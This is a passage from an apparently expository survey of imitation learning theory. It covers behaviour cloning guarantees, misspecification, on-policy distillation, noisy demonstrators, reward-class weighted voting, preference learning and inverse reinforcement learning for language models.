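where Δ is the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value. When Δ is small, the second term dominates and the loss shrinks almost as fast as it would for an optimal demonstrator.

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, so squaring that size, from a million policies to a million million, raises the first requirement from about 10,500 examples to about 18,800. Neural networks are still far too large for the bound to be practical. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can express up to 2 to the power of 32 million policies, which raises the bound to about 13 billion demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator. Networks of that size learn from far less, so the theorem is more useful for understanding which quantities matter than for predicting how much data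 a developer needs. The theorem also requires the class of policies to be small, and Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail if only the class of possible rewards is small.

### When no available policy fits

Realisability often fails. A small language model that learns from a larger one may be unable to express the larger model's policy, and a learner may lack information that its demonstrator used. In either case, researchers call the learner's policy class misspecified.

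Minimising log-loss can select the worse policy in this situation. Suppose the courier takes the ferry once in 1,000 trips and the bridge otherwise, for an average of 30.01 minutes. The learner can choose between only two policies. One always takes the bridge and averages 30 minutes, and the other flips a coin and averages 35. If the log contains even one ferry trip, the first policy has infinite log-loss and the learner picks the second. Collecting more trips makes this outcome more likely, because the log is more likely to include a ferry trip.

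One could fix this example by never letting a probability fall to zero, but long histories pose a more general problem. Guarantees for a misspecified class take the form

D²(learner, demonstrator) ≤ C × (the smallest D² that any policy in Π achieves) + (a term that shrinks with more data)

With realisability, the first term is zero. Without it, even with unlimited data, the learner's squared distance from the demonstrator may be C times that of the best policy in its class. If that policy's squared distance is 0.001 and C is 500, the learner's may be 0.5. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for the standard method of predicting one action or word at a time, C must grow at least in proportion to the horizon. Algorithms with a constant C exist, but they take too much computation to be practical, and Rohatgi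 and colleagues think an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case. They leave open whether interaction with the demonstrator could overcome this limit.

On-policy training is the natural thing to try, but the usual forms of it can fail as well. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, study a student that learns from a teacher it may be unable to reproduce. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from student to teacher,

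KL(student ‖ teacher) = the average, over histories that the student generates, of ln(student's probability/teacher's probability)

Cloning minimises the divergence from teacher to student, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do. Minimising the divergence from student to teacher instead lets a limited student concentrate on the part of the teacher's behaviour it can reproduce, and penalises it for actions the teacher would rarely take.

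Liu and colleagues construct a two-step problem with two candidate policies, one nearly perfect and one bad. The good policy behaves poorly in one state, which it almost never reaches but the bad policy often enters. If training starts with the bad policy, its histories often include that state, and the good policy looks worse on them. The learner therefore keeps the bad policy, even after many more rounds. With a random start, this failure occurs with a probability that doesn't shrink as training continues. DAgger and ordinary on-policy distillation, in which a student language model generates text and a teacher model assesses it, also judge policies on the learner's own histories.

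The remedy is to give each part of a history a weight equal to

min{1, (probability that the candidate would get there)/(probability that the current policy gets there)}

so that a candidate pays little for mistakes in places it would hardly ever visit. With this correction and a limit on how extreme the losses can be, Liu and colleagues obtain the best possible guarantee for on-policy training. They also obtain the same guarantee from a fixed set of the teacher's own histories, provided that the teacher reveals its probabilities for all actions at each step. So on-policy data are not essential even when the aim is to minimise an average over the student's behaviour.

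On-policy data can even be a disadvantage if the teacher reveals only the probability of the action that the student took. Suppose a student driver turns left and the instructor says that she would do so one time in 1,000. The student learns that left was a poor choice but not which other road was right, which watching the instructor drive would have shown.

### Small errors in continuous actions

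The argument based on counting whole histories works only if the copy can match the demonstrator exactly. This is reasonable for turns at a junction or words in a text, but not for a steering angle, where the copy will be off by a fraction of a degree at nearly every step. If both policies are deterministic, even tiny differences put the Hellinger distance between them at its maximum, because they never choose exactly the same action. The bound becomes useless, and the loss depends on whether the environment shrinks or magnifies small errors.

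Simchowitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the loss can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the environment and the demonstrator are both smooth and stable. For example, suppose a van tends to straighten itself, so that its distance from the centre of the lane halves at every step if the driver holds the wheel still. The demonstrator does this, and the van in the records is never more than a millimetre off centre. A copy has learned to steer in response to any offset, which adds one and a half times that offset at each step. On the recorded states, this error is at most 1.5 millimetres. But the copy's offset now doubles at every step (0.5 + 1.5 = 2), so a millimetre becomes more than a metre after ten steps.

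A learner could avoid this particular trap by never steering, but the theorem applies to every method that learns simple policies, which are roughly those whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness has a simple form. For any such method, some problem in the family that the theorem describes makes the error in use exponentially larger in the horizon than the smallest error a learner could achieve on the demonstrator's own states. More flexible policies, which can mix several distinct actions in the same state, do somewhat better, but they either have the exponential error too or improve with more data at a strictly slower rate in use than on the demonstrator's states. If the environment itself may be unstable, no method that learns from fixed records can avoid the exponential growth.

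Since a different training objective cannot solve the problem, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies other interventions. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. If the copy in the van example overreacts on the first step of an eight-step chunk and then holds the wheel still, an offset of 1 millimetre grows to 2, then shrinks to less than 0.02 by the end of the chunk. The van's stability reduces the error before the copy can magnify it again. This depends on a stable environment, because an unstable one would magnify the error during the chunk. Exploratory data collection instead addresses the gap in the records. For instance, an older method called DART adds noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the records include recoveries.

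The exponential results describe worst cases. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but cloning its demonstrator did not become harder as the episodes got longer.

### Demonstrators who slip

Cloning a demonstrator who makes mistakes reproduces the mistakes. The guarantees still hold, because they cover only the value the demonstrator actually earned. But a developer may want to match what the demonstrator would have earned without the mistakes, which is a much harder problem.

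Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a noisy demonstrator that follows a clean policy π\* with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action from some noise distribution ν:

noisy policy = (1 − η) × π\* + η × ν

The learner sees only the noisy policy's histories. Even if it knows η and ν exactly and corrects the log-loss for them, its guaranteed squared distance from the clean policy is larger by a factor of about

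(1 − η)^(−H−2)

than it would be without noise. With 5% noise this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that some problems really do require exponentially many histories. The reason is easy to see if one slip can ruin everything after it. At 5% noise, only about one 100-step history in 170 contains no slip at all, so the learner rarely sees what the clean policy does near the end of a successful run.

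On-policy training avoids this because the learner's actions, not the demonstrator's, determine the next state. If the learner asks which way to turn and the courier answers wrongly, the learner gets one bad label, but the van still goes where the learner steers it. The factor (1 − η)^(−2) replaces the exponential one, and at 5% noise it is about 1.1 for any horizon. The smaller factor requires that the noise not be much more likely than the policies being compared to pick actions those policies use. Deterministic policies always satisfy this condition. Without it, the data needed still grows only as a power of the horizon.

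A learner that doesn't know the noise may be unable to separate it from the clean policy using the data alone. The courier's 20 ferry trips, for example, could be lapses or choices. Sriraman and colleagues show that a learner doesn't need to know the noise if the clean policy is deterministic and its action is always the most common one. They ensure this by assuming that the noise rate is at most α, that the noise puts probability at most ρ on any one action, and that α(1 + ρ) < 1. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − α, and every wrong one at most αρ, which is smaller. If the noise always picks the same wrong action, α must be below one half. If the noise is spread evenly over 1,000 words, the condition allows a noise rate of 99%, although the guarantee then requires about 12,000 times as much data as it would without noise.

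Two experiments test these ideas on language models. In the first, small transformers learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The demonstrator was a model that solved the task almost perfectly. In the noisy version, each token had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and after the first error every later token was random. A chain of 31 tokens would contain no errors about once in 1,000 attempts. With the clean demonstrator, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. With the noisy one, cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions, while NAIL, the on-policy method that Sriraman and colleagues propose, reached perfect accuracy.

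Standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing from the noisy demonstrator, so letting the student generate the text is not enough. The difference is that standard distillation samples the student's tokens according to their probabilities, while NAIL always takes the most probable token. In this experiment, a single wrong token turns all of the demonstrator's later advice into noise, so random sampling is especially harmful. The experiment therefore favours NAIL more than it would if the demonstrator could recover from errors.

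The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The teacher was the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version. Sriraman and colleagues created noise by raising the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and none at 4. Only one of NAIL's two variants, the one that minimises the reverse KL divergence, achieved more than zero accuracy when it learned from the noisy teacher. The noisy teacher's answers to individual steps must still have contained some information about the clean teacher, even though its complete solutions were always wrong.

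With the clean teacher, every on-policy method did substantially better than cloning, which the noise model doesn't explain. The student was smaller than the teacher, so misspecification may be part of the reason, but the experiment can't separate its effect from other differences between the methods. Sriraman and colleagues describe their experiments as limited in scope and scale.

| Condition | Claim that fails | Remedy |
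|---|---|---|
| The total reward, or the logarithm of the number of policies, grows with the horizon | Cloning's loss does not depend on the horizon | More histories, or a policy that applies the same rule at every step |
| The demonstrator is imperfect and randomises | The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/m | More data: about 100 times as much for a target loss of 0.01 |
| The policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy | With enough data, cloning comes close to the best policy in the class | A larger class; for the reverse KL divergence, reweighted on-policy training or a suitable method for the teacher's own histories |
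| Actions are continuous and the environment is stable | Errors grow at most as a power of the horizon | Action chunking, or demonstrations that include recoveries |
| Actions are continuous and the environment may be unstable | Some method that uses only fixed records avoids exponential growth | Interaction during training, which the theorem does not rule out |
| The demonstrator slips at random, and the aim is to match its clean policy | A feasible number of recorded histories is enough | On-policy training, if the noise is known or the right action is always the most common |
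| The policy class is realisable and the records are clean | On-policy training always needs less data than cloning | None in the worst case; knowing the environment's transition probabilities can help |

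## Can a learner match the demonstrator's reward without copying it?

Cloning matches the demonstrator's reward whatever that reward is, but a guarantee this broad requires a close copy. A learner that already knows something about the reward may not need to copy the demonstrator as closely.

Joshi and colleagues give an extreme case in which a learner can easily earn full reward but can't reliably copy the demonstrator. Suppose every question has two possible answers and both are correct. Any answer earns full reward, so the learner needs no data. Suppose also that there are 2m equally likely questions, and that the demonstrator chose its answer to each one by a single coin toss and always gives that answer. After m demonstrations, the learner has seen at most half of the questions and can only guess the demonstrator's answers to the rest. On average, it will therefore disagree with the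 demonstrator on at least a quarter of all questions. No fixed number of demonstrations is enough for every version of this problem, because for any m there is a version with 2m questions.

### Small classes of demonstrators and small classes of rewards

The guarantees for cloning assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class Π, and they require an amount of data that grows with ln|Π|. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward belongs to a known class, which we now call R, and let the demonstrator follow any policy. As before, each task is a single question and answer, with a reward between 0 and 1. In the olympiad example, a policy class would have to describe how particular students write up their proofs, while a reward class only has to describe what makes a proof correct.

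If the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small class of rewards is weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Given a policy class Π, we can build a reward from each policy that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to every other answer. This yields at most |Π| rewards. The true reward need not be among them, because an optimal demonstrator gives only best answers. If 99% of the time the learner gives an answer that the demonstrator might have given, then its answer is a best one at least 99% of the time, and it loses at most 0.01 in reward. A method that succeeds with small classes of rewards therefore also succeeds with small classes of optimal demonstrators.

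The construction can't be reversed to recover a single policy from a reward, because infinitely many policies maximise the same reward by choosing among the correct answers in different proportions. Even if we count only policies that pick uniformly from some subset of the correct answers, a question with ten correct answers allows 1,023 subsets, and 100 such questions allow more than 10³⁰⁰ policies. The comparison assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. If some of its answers are wrong, a reward for giving any answer it might give also rewards its mistakes.

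### Where maximum likelihood goes wrong

Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the class contains two rewards. Under r₀, only 0 is correct, and under r₀₁, both answers are. Let r₀ be the true reward, so that an optimal demonstrator always answers 0.

Maximum likelihood needs a class of policies to search, and the natural choice is every policy that gives only correct answers according to one of the two rewards. On a recorded question, the likelihood is highest when the policy answers 0 with certainty. Questions outside the record don't affect the likelihood. Since all the demonstrations are correct under r₀₁, the class includes a policy that answers 0 to every recorded question and 1 to every other. That policy gives the record a probability of 1, the highest possible, but answers every new question incorrectly.

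Theorem 1 states that there is a class of two rewards over two answers, and a demonstrator with a value of 1, for which maximum likelihood can fail with any number of demonstrations. For every number of demonstrations m and every ε between 0 and 1, there is a distribution of questions under which some maximum-likelihood policy has a value of at most ε. The proof uses m/ε equally likely questions. With 1,000 demonstrations and ε = 0.01, there are 100,000 questions. The demonstrations cover at most 1,000 of them, so a maximum-likelihood policy that gets all the others wrong scores at most 1%.

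The word "some" matters because always answering 0 also maximises the likelihood. The theorem shows only that the likelihood does not favour the good policy over the bad one. One might try to break the tie by allowing only one policy for each reward, the one that chooses uniformly among its correct answers. This works in the example, because always answering 0 gives m demonstrations a probability of 1, while choosing at random gives them a probability of (1/2)ᵐ.

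Theorem 2 shows that the repair fails in other cases. For every ε, there is a pair of rewards, a single question and a demonstrator with a value of 1 for which the unique maximum-likelihood policy in the smaller class has a value of at most ε, however many demonstrations there are. For ε = 0.01, the question has 200 possible answers. Of these, 100 are correct under one reward, r₁, and 101 under the true reward, r₂. Only y\*, which the demonstrator always gives, is correct under both. The policy for r₁ produces y\* with probability 1/100 and the policy for r₂ with probability 1/101, so each demonstration slightly favours the policy for r₁. After 1,000 demonstrations, the data are about 21,000 times as probable under that policy as under the policy for r₂. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the policy for r₁, which gives a wrong answer 99% of the time.

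The problem in this second case is misspecification, because the class contains no policy that always answers y\*. A learner that repeated the recorded answer would have earned full reward. The theorems rule out two natural ways of turning a class of rewards into a class of policies, but a less obvious way might still work.

### Voting with weights

The method that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps all the candidate rewards in play and gives each one a weight, initially 1. For each question, the learner

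1. adds up, for every possible answer, the weights of the rewards that accept it, and gives the answer with the highest total;
2. sees the demonstrator's answer, and sets to zero the weight of every reward that rejects it;
3. doubles the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

This example shows what the doubling achieves even though the learner is never told whether its own answer was correct. The five candidates are the true reward T and four wrong rewards, W₁ to W₄. On each of four questions, the learner chooses between answers A and B. Answer A is correct under every wrong reward but not under T. Answer B is correct under every reward except one, which is W₁ on the first question, W₂ on the second, and so on. The demonstrator always gives B.

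Without the doubling, A and B tie at four votes each on the first question. If the learner picks A, it is wrong, and the demonstration eliminates only W₁. The next question is a tie at three votes each, and with bad luck in the ties the learner makes four mistakes in all. With the doubling, T has a weight of 2 after the first question, so B wins the second question by four to three and keeps winning. In general, plain majority voting can make as many as |R| − 1 mistakes.

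With the doubling, and if the demonstrations are always correct, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. To prove this, let A be the total weight of the rewards that accept only the demonstrator's answer to a given question, B the total weight of those that accept only the learner's, and C the total weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so B + C ≥ A + C, which gives B ≥ A. The update doubles the weights counted in A, which adds A to the total, and removes at least B, so the total never rises above its starting value, |R|.

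The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never falls to zero. It doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake, because a mistake is an answer that the true reward rejects. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, and since one weight cannot exceed the total,

2ᴹ ≤ |R|, and so M ≤ log₂|R|

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces.

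In the example with r₀ and r₀₁, answer 0 starts with a weight of 2, because both rewards accept it, and answer 1 starts with a weight of 1. The learner therefore answers 0. If the demonstrator also answers 0, no weight changes. The learner keeps answering 0 as long as the demonstrator does too, which is correct under either reward, but it doesn't find out which reward is true. If r₀₁ is true and the demonstrator answers 1, this rules out r₀ and the two answers tie, but either answer is then correct. The method also solves the example behind Theorem 2, because y\* is the only answer that both rewards accept.

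The learner doesn't need to copy the demonstrator closely, because the guarantee covers only the rewards in R. It meets the guarantee by finding answers that do well under every reward the demonstrations haven't ruled out.

To obtain a fixed policy from m demonstrations, the learner goes through them once, stores the policy it used at each step, and picks one of the stored policies at random for each new question. If the questions are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected loss is the expected number of mistakes divided by m, or at most log₂|R|/m. For a million rewards, about 2,000 demonstrations bring this down to 0.01. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ has larger constants:

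loss ≤ (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m

With logarithms to base 2 and δ = 0.05, a loss of 0.01 now requires about 38,000 demonstrations, compared with 10,500 for cloning with a million policies. So this bound is no better than cloning's when the reward and policy classes are the same size. The method is useful when we have a small class of rewards but no small class of policies.

If the demonstrator sometimes gives inferior answers, one disagreement is not enough to discard a reward. The general update multiplies each reward's weight by

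(1 + γ)^(learner's shortfall) × (1 − γ)^(demonstrator's shortfall)

where a shortfall is the amount by which an answer misses the best possible score under that reward, and γ is a step size between 0 and 1. Apart from constants, the loss is then at most √(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m, if the learner sets γ using a bound Δ on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best value. Joshi and colleagues also treat the case in which the learner may submit k answers and needs only one to be right. If the demonstrations are correct, multiplying by k + 1 instead of doubling lowers the limit on mistakes to log|R| in base k + 1. With three attempts and a million rewards, that is nine mistakes instead of 19.

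### An older method and the game behind it

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had proposed a similar method in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), which Joshi and colleagues learned of while preparing their paper. The method applies to decision problems with many steps, where actions may have random results but the learner knows their probabilities. The reward is a weighted combination of known features, such as speed and safety. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, compares it with the demonstrator on each feature, adjusts the weights, and repeats. If we treat each candidate reward as a feature, the algorithm becomes much like the weighted vote.

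*Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) explains such methods as a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the reward in the class that gives the largest gap between the demonstrator's performance and the policy's. If the learner keeps this gap small for every reward in the class, it is also small under the true reward, because the true reward is in the class. In the two-reward example, a policy that answers 1 with probability p trails the demonstrator by p under r₀ and by nothing under r₀₁. The opponent will choose r₀, so the learner should set p to zero.

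Joshi and colleagues distinguish this approach from inverse reinforcement learning. The game uses rewards to tell the learner's policy apart from the demonstrator's, and none of these rewards has to explain the demonstrator's behaviour well. They say that on one-step tasks, even with an optimal demonstrator, Syed and Schapire's analysis would give a loss proportional to √(log|R|/m), while the weighted vote's loss is proportional to log|R|/m. Syed and Schapire's algorithm also makes several passes over the data, while the weighted vote makes only one.

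The newer method applies to fewer tasks. It handles one-step tasks, and longer ones only if each action has a single possible result, because the learner can then treat a whole sequence of actions as one answer. Writing meets this condition, since adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. The method doesn't cover a courier whose ferry sometimes runs late, because the courier couldn't react to a delay if every move were fixed in advance.

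The learner must also be given a class of candidate rewards that contains the true one. If every candidate marks at least one correct demonstration as wrong, the simple version of the algorithm reduces all the weights to zero and can no longer take a weighted vote.

Computation is the most serious obstacle. A straightforward implementation stores a weight for every possible reward function, which means about 18 billion billion weights if the function has only two 32-bit parameters. For each question, the learner must also find the answer with the highest weighted total among all possible answers. If the answer is a written proof, it must search an enormous number of texts. Joshi and colleagues hope that approximate versions of the method will be practical, but leave open whether these could replace maximum likelihood in training language models.

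### When judging is simpler than doing

Developers of language models already learn rewards, though usually from preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. An offline method, commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the policy directly to fit the comparisons. An online method first fits a reward model, a network that scores complete answers, and then trains the policy by reinforcement learning on answers the policy generates.

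Training a reward model on human comparisons and then optimising a policy against it online tends to work better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The extra step cannot add information, because the reward model has learned only from the comparisons, and its scores for new answers are not new human judgements. They mainly study preferences but argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations.

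They first prove that under idealised conditions the detour makes no difference. For a policy π and a complete answer z, define

r_π(z) = the sum of log π(word | text so far) over the words of z

which is the logarithm of the probability that π writes z. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards of this form. Both routes begin by choosing the r_π that makes the observed comparisons most likely. The offline route stops there and uses π. The online route goes on to look for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a measure of randomness that keeps the policy from always giving the same answer. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward). But exp(r_π(z)) is simply the probability that π writes z, so the second stage returns the same π.

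The theorem assumes that both stages find the exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for demonstrations. One version of a method called SPIN trains a model to prefer the demonstrator's answers to its own. On average, this version makes the same updates as ordinary cloning.

They argue that the advantage arises in practice because judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, and a few examples may be enough to convey that rule, but a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a policy that writes text must choose each word in light of everything that might follow, while a reward model evaluates the finished text.

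Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same kind of network. The two classes are then equally large, so a counting argument like the one for small reward classes does not work. Swamy and colleagues also assume that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. The first stage will then find a simple reward, and the second stage will consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They prove that, if these restricted classes are rich enough, the result matches maximum likelihood over that smaller set of policies. Swamy describes this as trading computation for data.

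To test the explanation, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise text. They used DPO for both the offline and online routes, so that the optimiser could not account for any difference. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same human comparisons. For the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest and lowest. The online route scored clearly higher when GPT-4o judged the final summaries. Without any new human data, a round of online training also improved a policy already trained offline.

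Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Both routes took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Nearly tripling the number of texts used for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from a narrow set of summaries, so a wider range of data for the reward model doesn't explain the gain either. But a reward model much smaller than the policy selected good summaries about as well as one of the same size, as one would expect if judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

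The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear, and two experiments tested this. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and online training raised their win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this experiment.

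A two-word summary may also leave less room for improvement of any kind, which could explain the first result. That explanation fits the ROUGE-L result less well, because a further pass of offline training still raised the score slightly. All these experiments concern summarisation, however, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that attempts to refute their hypothesis have failed. They also predict that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, since the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere. Their experiments did not reach that point, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of training data.

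The loss of the advantage on very short tasks is compatible with the results of Joshi and colleagues on single-step tasks. Their single step can be an entire proof, and their demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way, so one reward corresponds to a great many policies. In the analysis of Swamy and colleagues, the entropy term gives each reward exactly one best policy. When the task is a single short choice, that policy is no more complicated than the reward.

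When the reward is uncertain, the weighted vote looks for an answer that is correct under several candidate rewards, while the online route commits to one learned reward and optimises it. In the example with two rewards, a learner that committed to r₀₁ and included the entropy term would answer 1 half the time, which would be wrong if r₀ were the true reward. Demonstrations of 0 can never rule out r₀₁, but a consistent human preference for 0 over 1 would be evidence against it.

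## Can the demonstrator's reward be worked out from its behaviour?

A learner can match the courier's results without knowing what the courier wants, but it then has little to guide it when a tunnel opens. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, look for the demonstrator's actual reward because a reward that merely fits the behaviour in one environment may give wrong predictions in another. They ask how much behaviour can reveal about the reward when the learner has unlimited data and so knows the demonstrator's policy exactly.

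### Two rewards with the same best policy

In Santana's example with two places, A and B, the agent earns 1 for each step it stays in B and nothing otherwise. Suppose every move between the two succeeds and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The best policy is then to go to B and stay there, which is worth 2 starting from B and 1 starting from A.

Now assign each place a number Φ, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for every step:

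γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Added amount | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

The best policy under the new reward is still to go to B and stay there, even though staying in B now gives a reward of −1 per step. Under either reward, if the agent acts optimally after its first step, moving from A to B gives a return 0.5 higher than staying in A, and staying in B gives a return 1.5 higher than leaving.

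This happens because the added amounts cancel when we sum them over a history. Each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next, which leaves only −Φ(starting state), and the agent's choices don't affect where it starts. Changing a reward this way is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

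### Every reward that fits

A demonstrator that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. One that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more, provided it takes much worse actions less often than slightly worse ones. Cao and colleagues assume a demonstrator that maximises its expected total reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where a larger λ makes it act more randomly.

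Let V(s) be the most that such a demonstrator can expect from state s onwards, including the entropy bonus. Let Q(s, a) be what it can expect if it first takes action a, before counting the entropy bonus for the present choice:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

The optimal policy and its value are then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / ∑_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

V(s) = λ log ∑_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

The sum in the first equation equals exp(V(s)/λ), so π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). If we take logarithms, substitute for Q and rearrange, we get

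r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can take its place. To see why, define a reward by the formula with v instead of V. Then r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Putting this into the equation for V gives

λ log ∑_b π(b | s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and for γ below 1 that equation has only one solution. The policy π is therefore optimal for the new reward, and v is its value function.

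Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy gives three independent probabilities in each state, or 30 in all, so ten unknowns remain, one value of v for each state. Within a single environment, any two rewards that fit the policy differ by potential shaping.

### Turning a copy into a reward

Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), so anyone who has cloned a policy can write down a reward for which the copy is optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to cloning by maximum likelihood when restricted to rewards of this kind. But this reward makes every state equally valuable, so the reward for each action already includes all the benefits that follow from it.

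Suppose the courier can leave the depot by the left or right road. The left road leads to the customer, where the courier earns a reward of 2 for handing over the parcel. The right road leads to an empty yard, where it earns nothing. The courier earns nothing for taking either road itself. With λ = 1 and no discounting, it goes left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

With v = 0, the formula assigns a reward of ln 0.88 = −0.13 to the left road, −2.13 to the right road, and 0 to handing over the parcel. With v = 2 at the customer, 0 at the yard and 2.13 at the depot, the formula gives the true reward: −0.13 + 2.13 − 2 = 0 for the left road, −2.13 + 2.13 − 0 = 0 for the right road, and 2 for handing over the parcel.

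Now suppose engineers reroute the roads so that the left one leads to the yard and the right one to the customer. An agent that plans with the true reward goes right 88% of the time. An agent that plans with the reward from v = 0 still goes left 88% of the time and delivers only 12% of the parcels. Potential shaping would be harmless here if someone recalculated the added amounts from where each road now leads, but the reward λ log π still includes amounts based on where the roads used to lead.

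### Do language models already contain a reward?

A language model trained by next-token prediction is a cloned policy. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and its demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) claims that any such model already contains a powerful reward model that could replace one trained on human preferences.

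The network produces a number for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the exponential formula that relates Q to π above. Li and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q, calculate V from them, and obtain

r̂(s, a) = λ log π̂(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

This is Cao and colleagues' formula without discounting. It also has no average over next states, because adding a token has only one possible result. Li and colleagues prove that the logits solve an established inverse reinforcement learning problem. The proof is short because that problem can be rearranged into maximum likelihood.

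The result does not determine a unique reward. Adding the same number to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. For example, raising two tokens' logits from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5 leaves their probabilities at 0.88 and 0.12 but raises V from 2.13 to 7.13. The added number can differ between contexts, so it plays the same role as the free function v.

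*LC-ERD* (2026) claims that the logits determine V up to a constant, and that this removes the ambiguity. A particular set of logits does determine V, but the training text determines only the probabilities. The paper also selects the smallest reward that fits, but gives no evidence that this choice among the candidates is correct. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) add to maximum likelihood a term that links the values of successive states. Such a term can favour some choices of v over others, but that preference comes from the designer.

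Li and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy could not reveal the true reward. Their theorem is about comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Over a complete response, the V terms cancel except for the first:

total reward = λ log(probability that the model writes the response) + V(prompt)

Since V(prompt) is the same for both responses, the one the model is more likely to write gets the higher reward. If the writers of the training text maximised the true reward plus entropy, then by the theorem the probability of preferring one response to the other differs from its true value by at most λHε/2. Here H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any log-probability. With λ = 1 and 500 tokens, this bound reaches 1 at ε = 0.004 and is uninformative for larger ε.

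What the reward means depends largely on what is assumed about the writers. For any body of text, some reward will fit, but it may measure only how common each phrase is. If people repeat a misconception ten times as often as the correct answer, a model that has learned those frequencies gives the misconception a reward λ ln 10 (about 2.3λ) higher. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that match the patterns it has learned.

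Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with this reward improves the bound on the loss from one that grows with H² to one that grows with H. In the proof, the reinforcement learning stage maximises the reward with no entropy term, which means always writing the single most probable response. With the entropy term, the optimum would be the original model, as in the equivalence result of Swamy and colleagues. So the theorem describes a benefit of acting less randomly. It also compares two upper bounds, and the cloned model's actual loss could be well below its bound. Li and colleagues note that a second round of training would change nothing further, because the new policy is already optimal for its reward.

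On the RM-Bench benchmark, the reward picked the better of two responses 70.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the best of three other methods that need no training and 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. On the hardest comparisons it was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had been trained to follow instructions, so some of its ability to recognise a good response may come from training other than next-token prediction.

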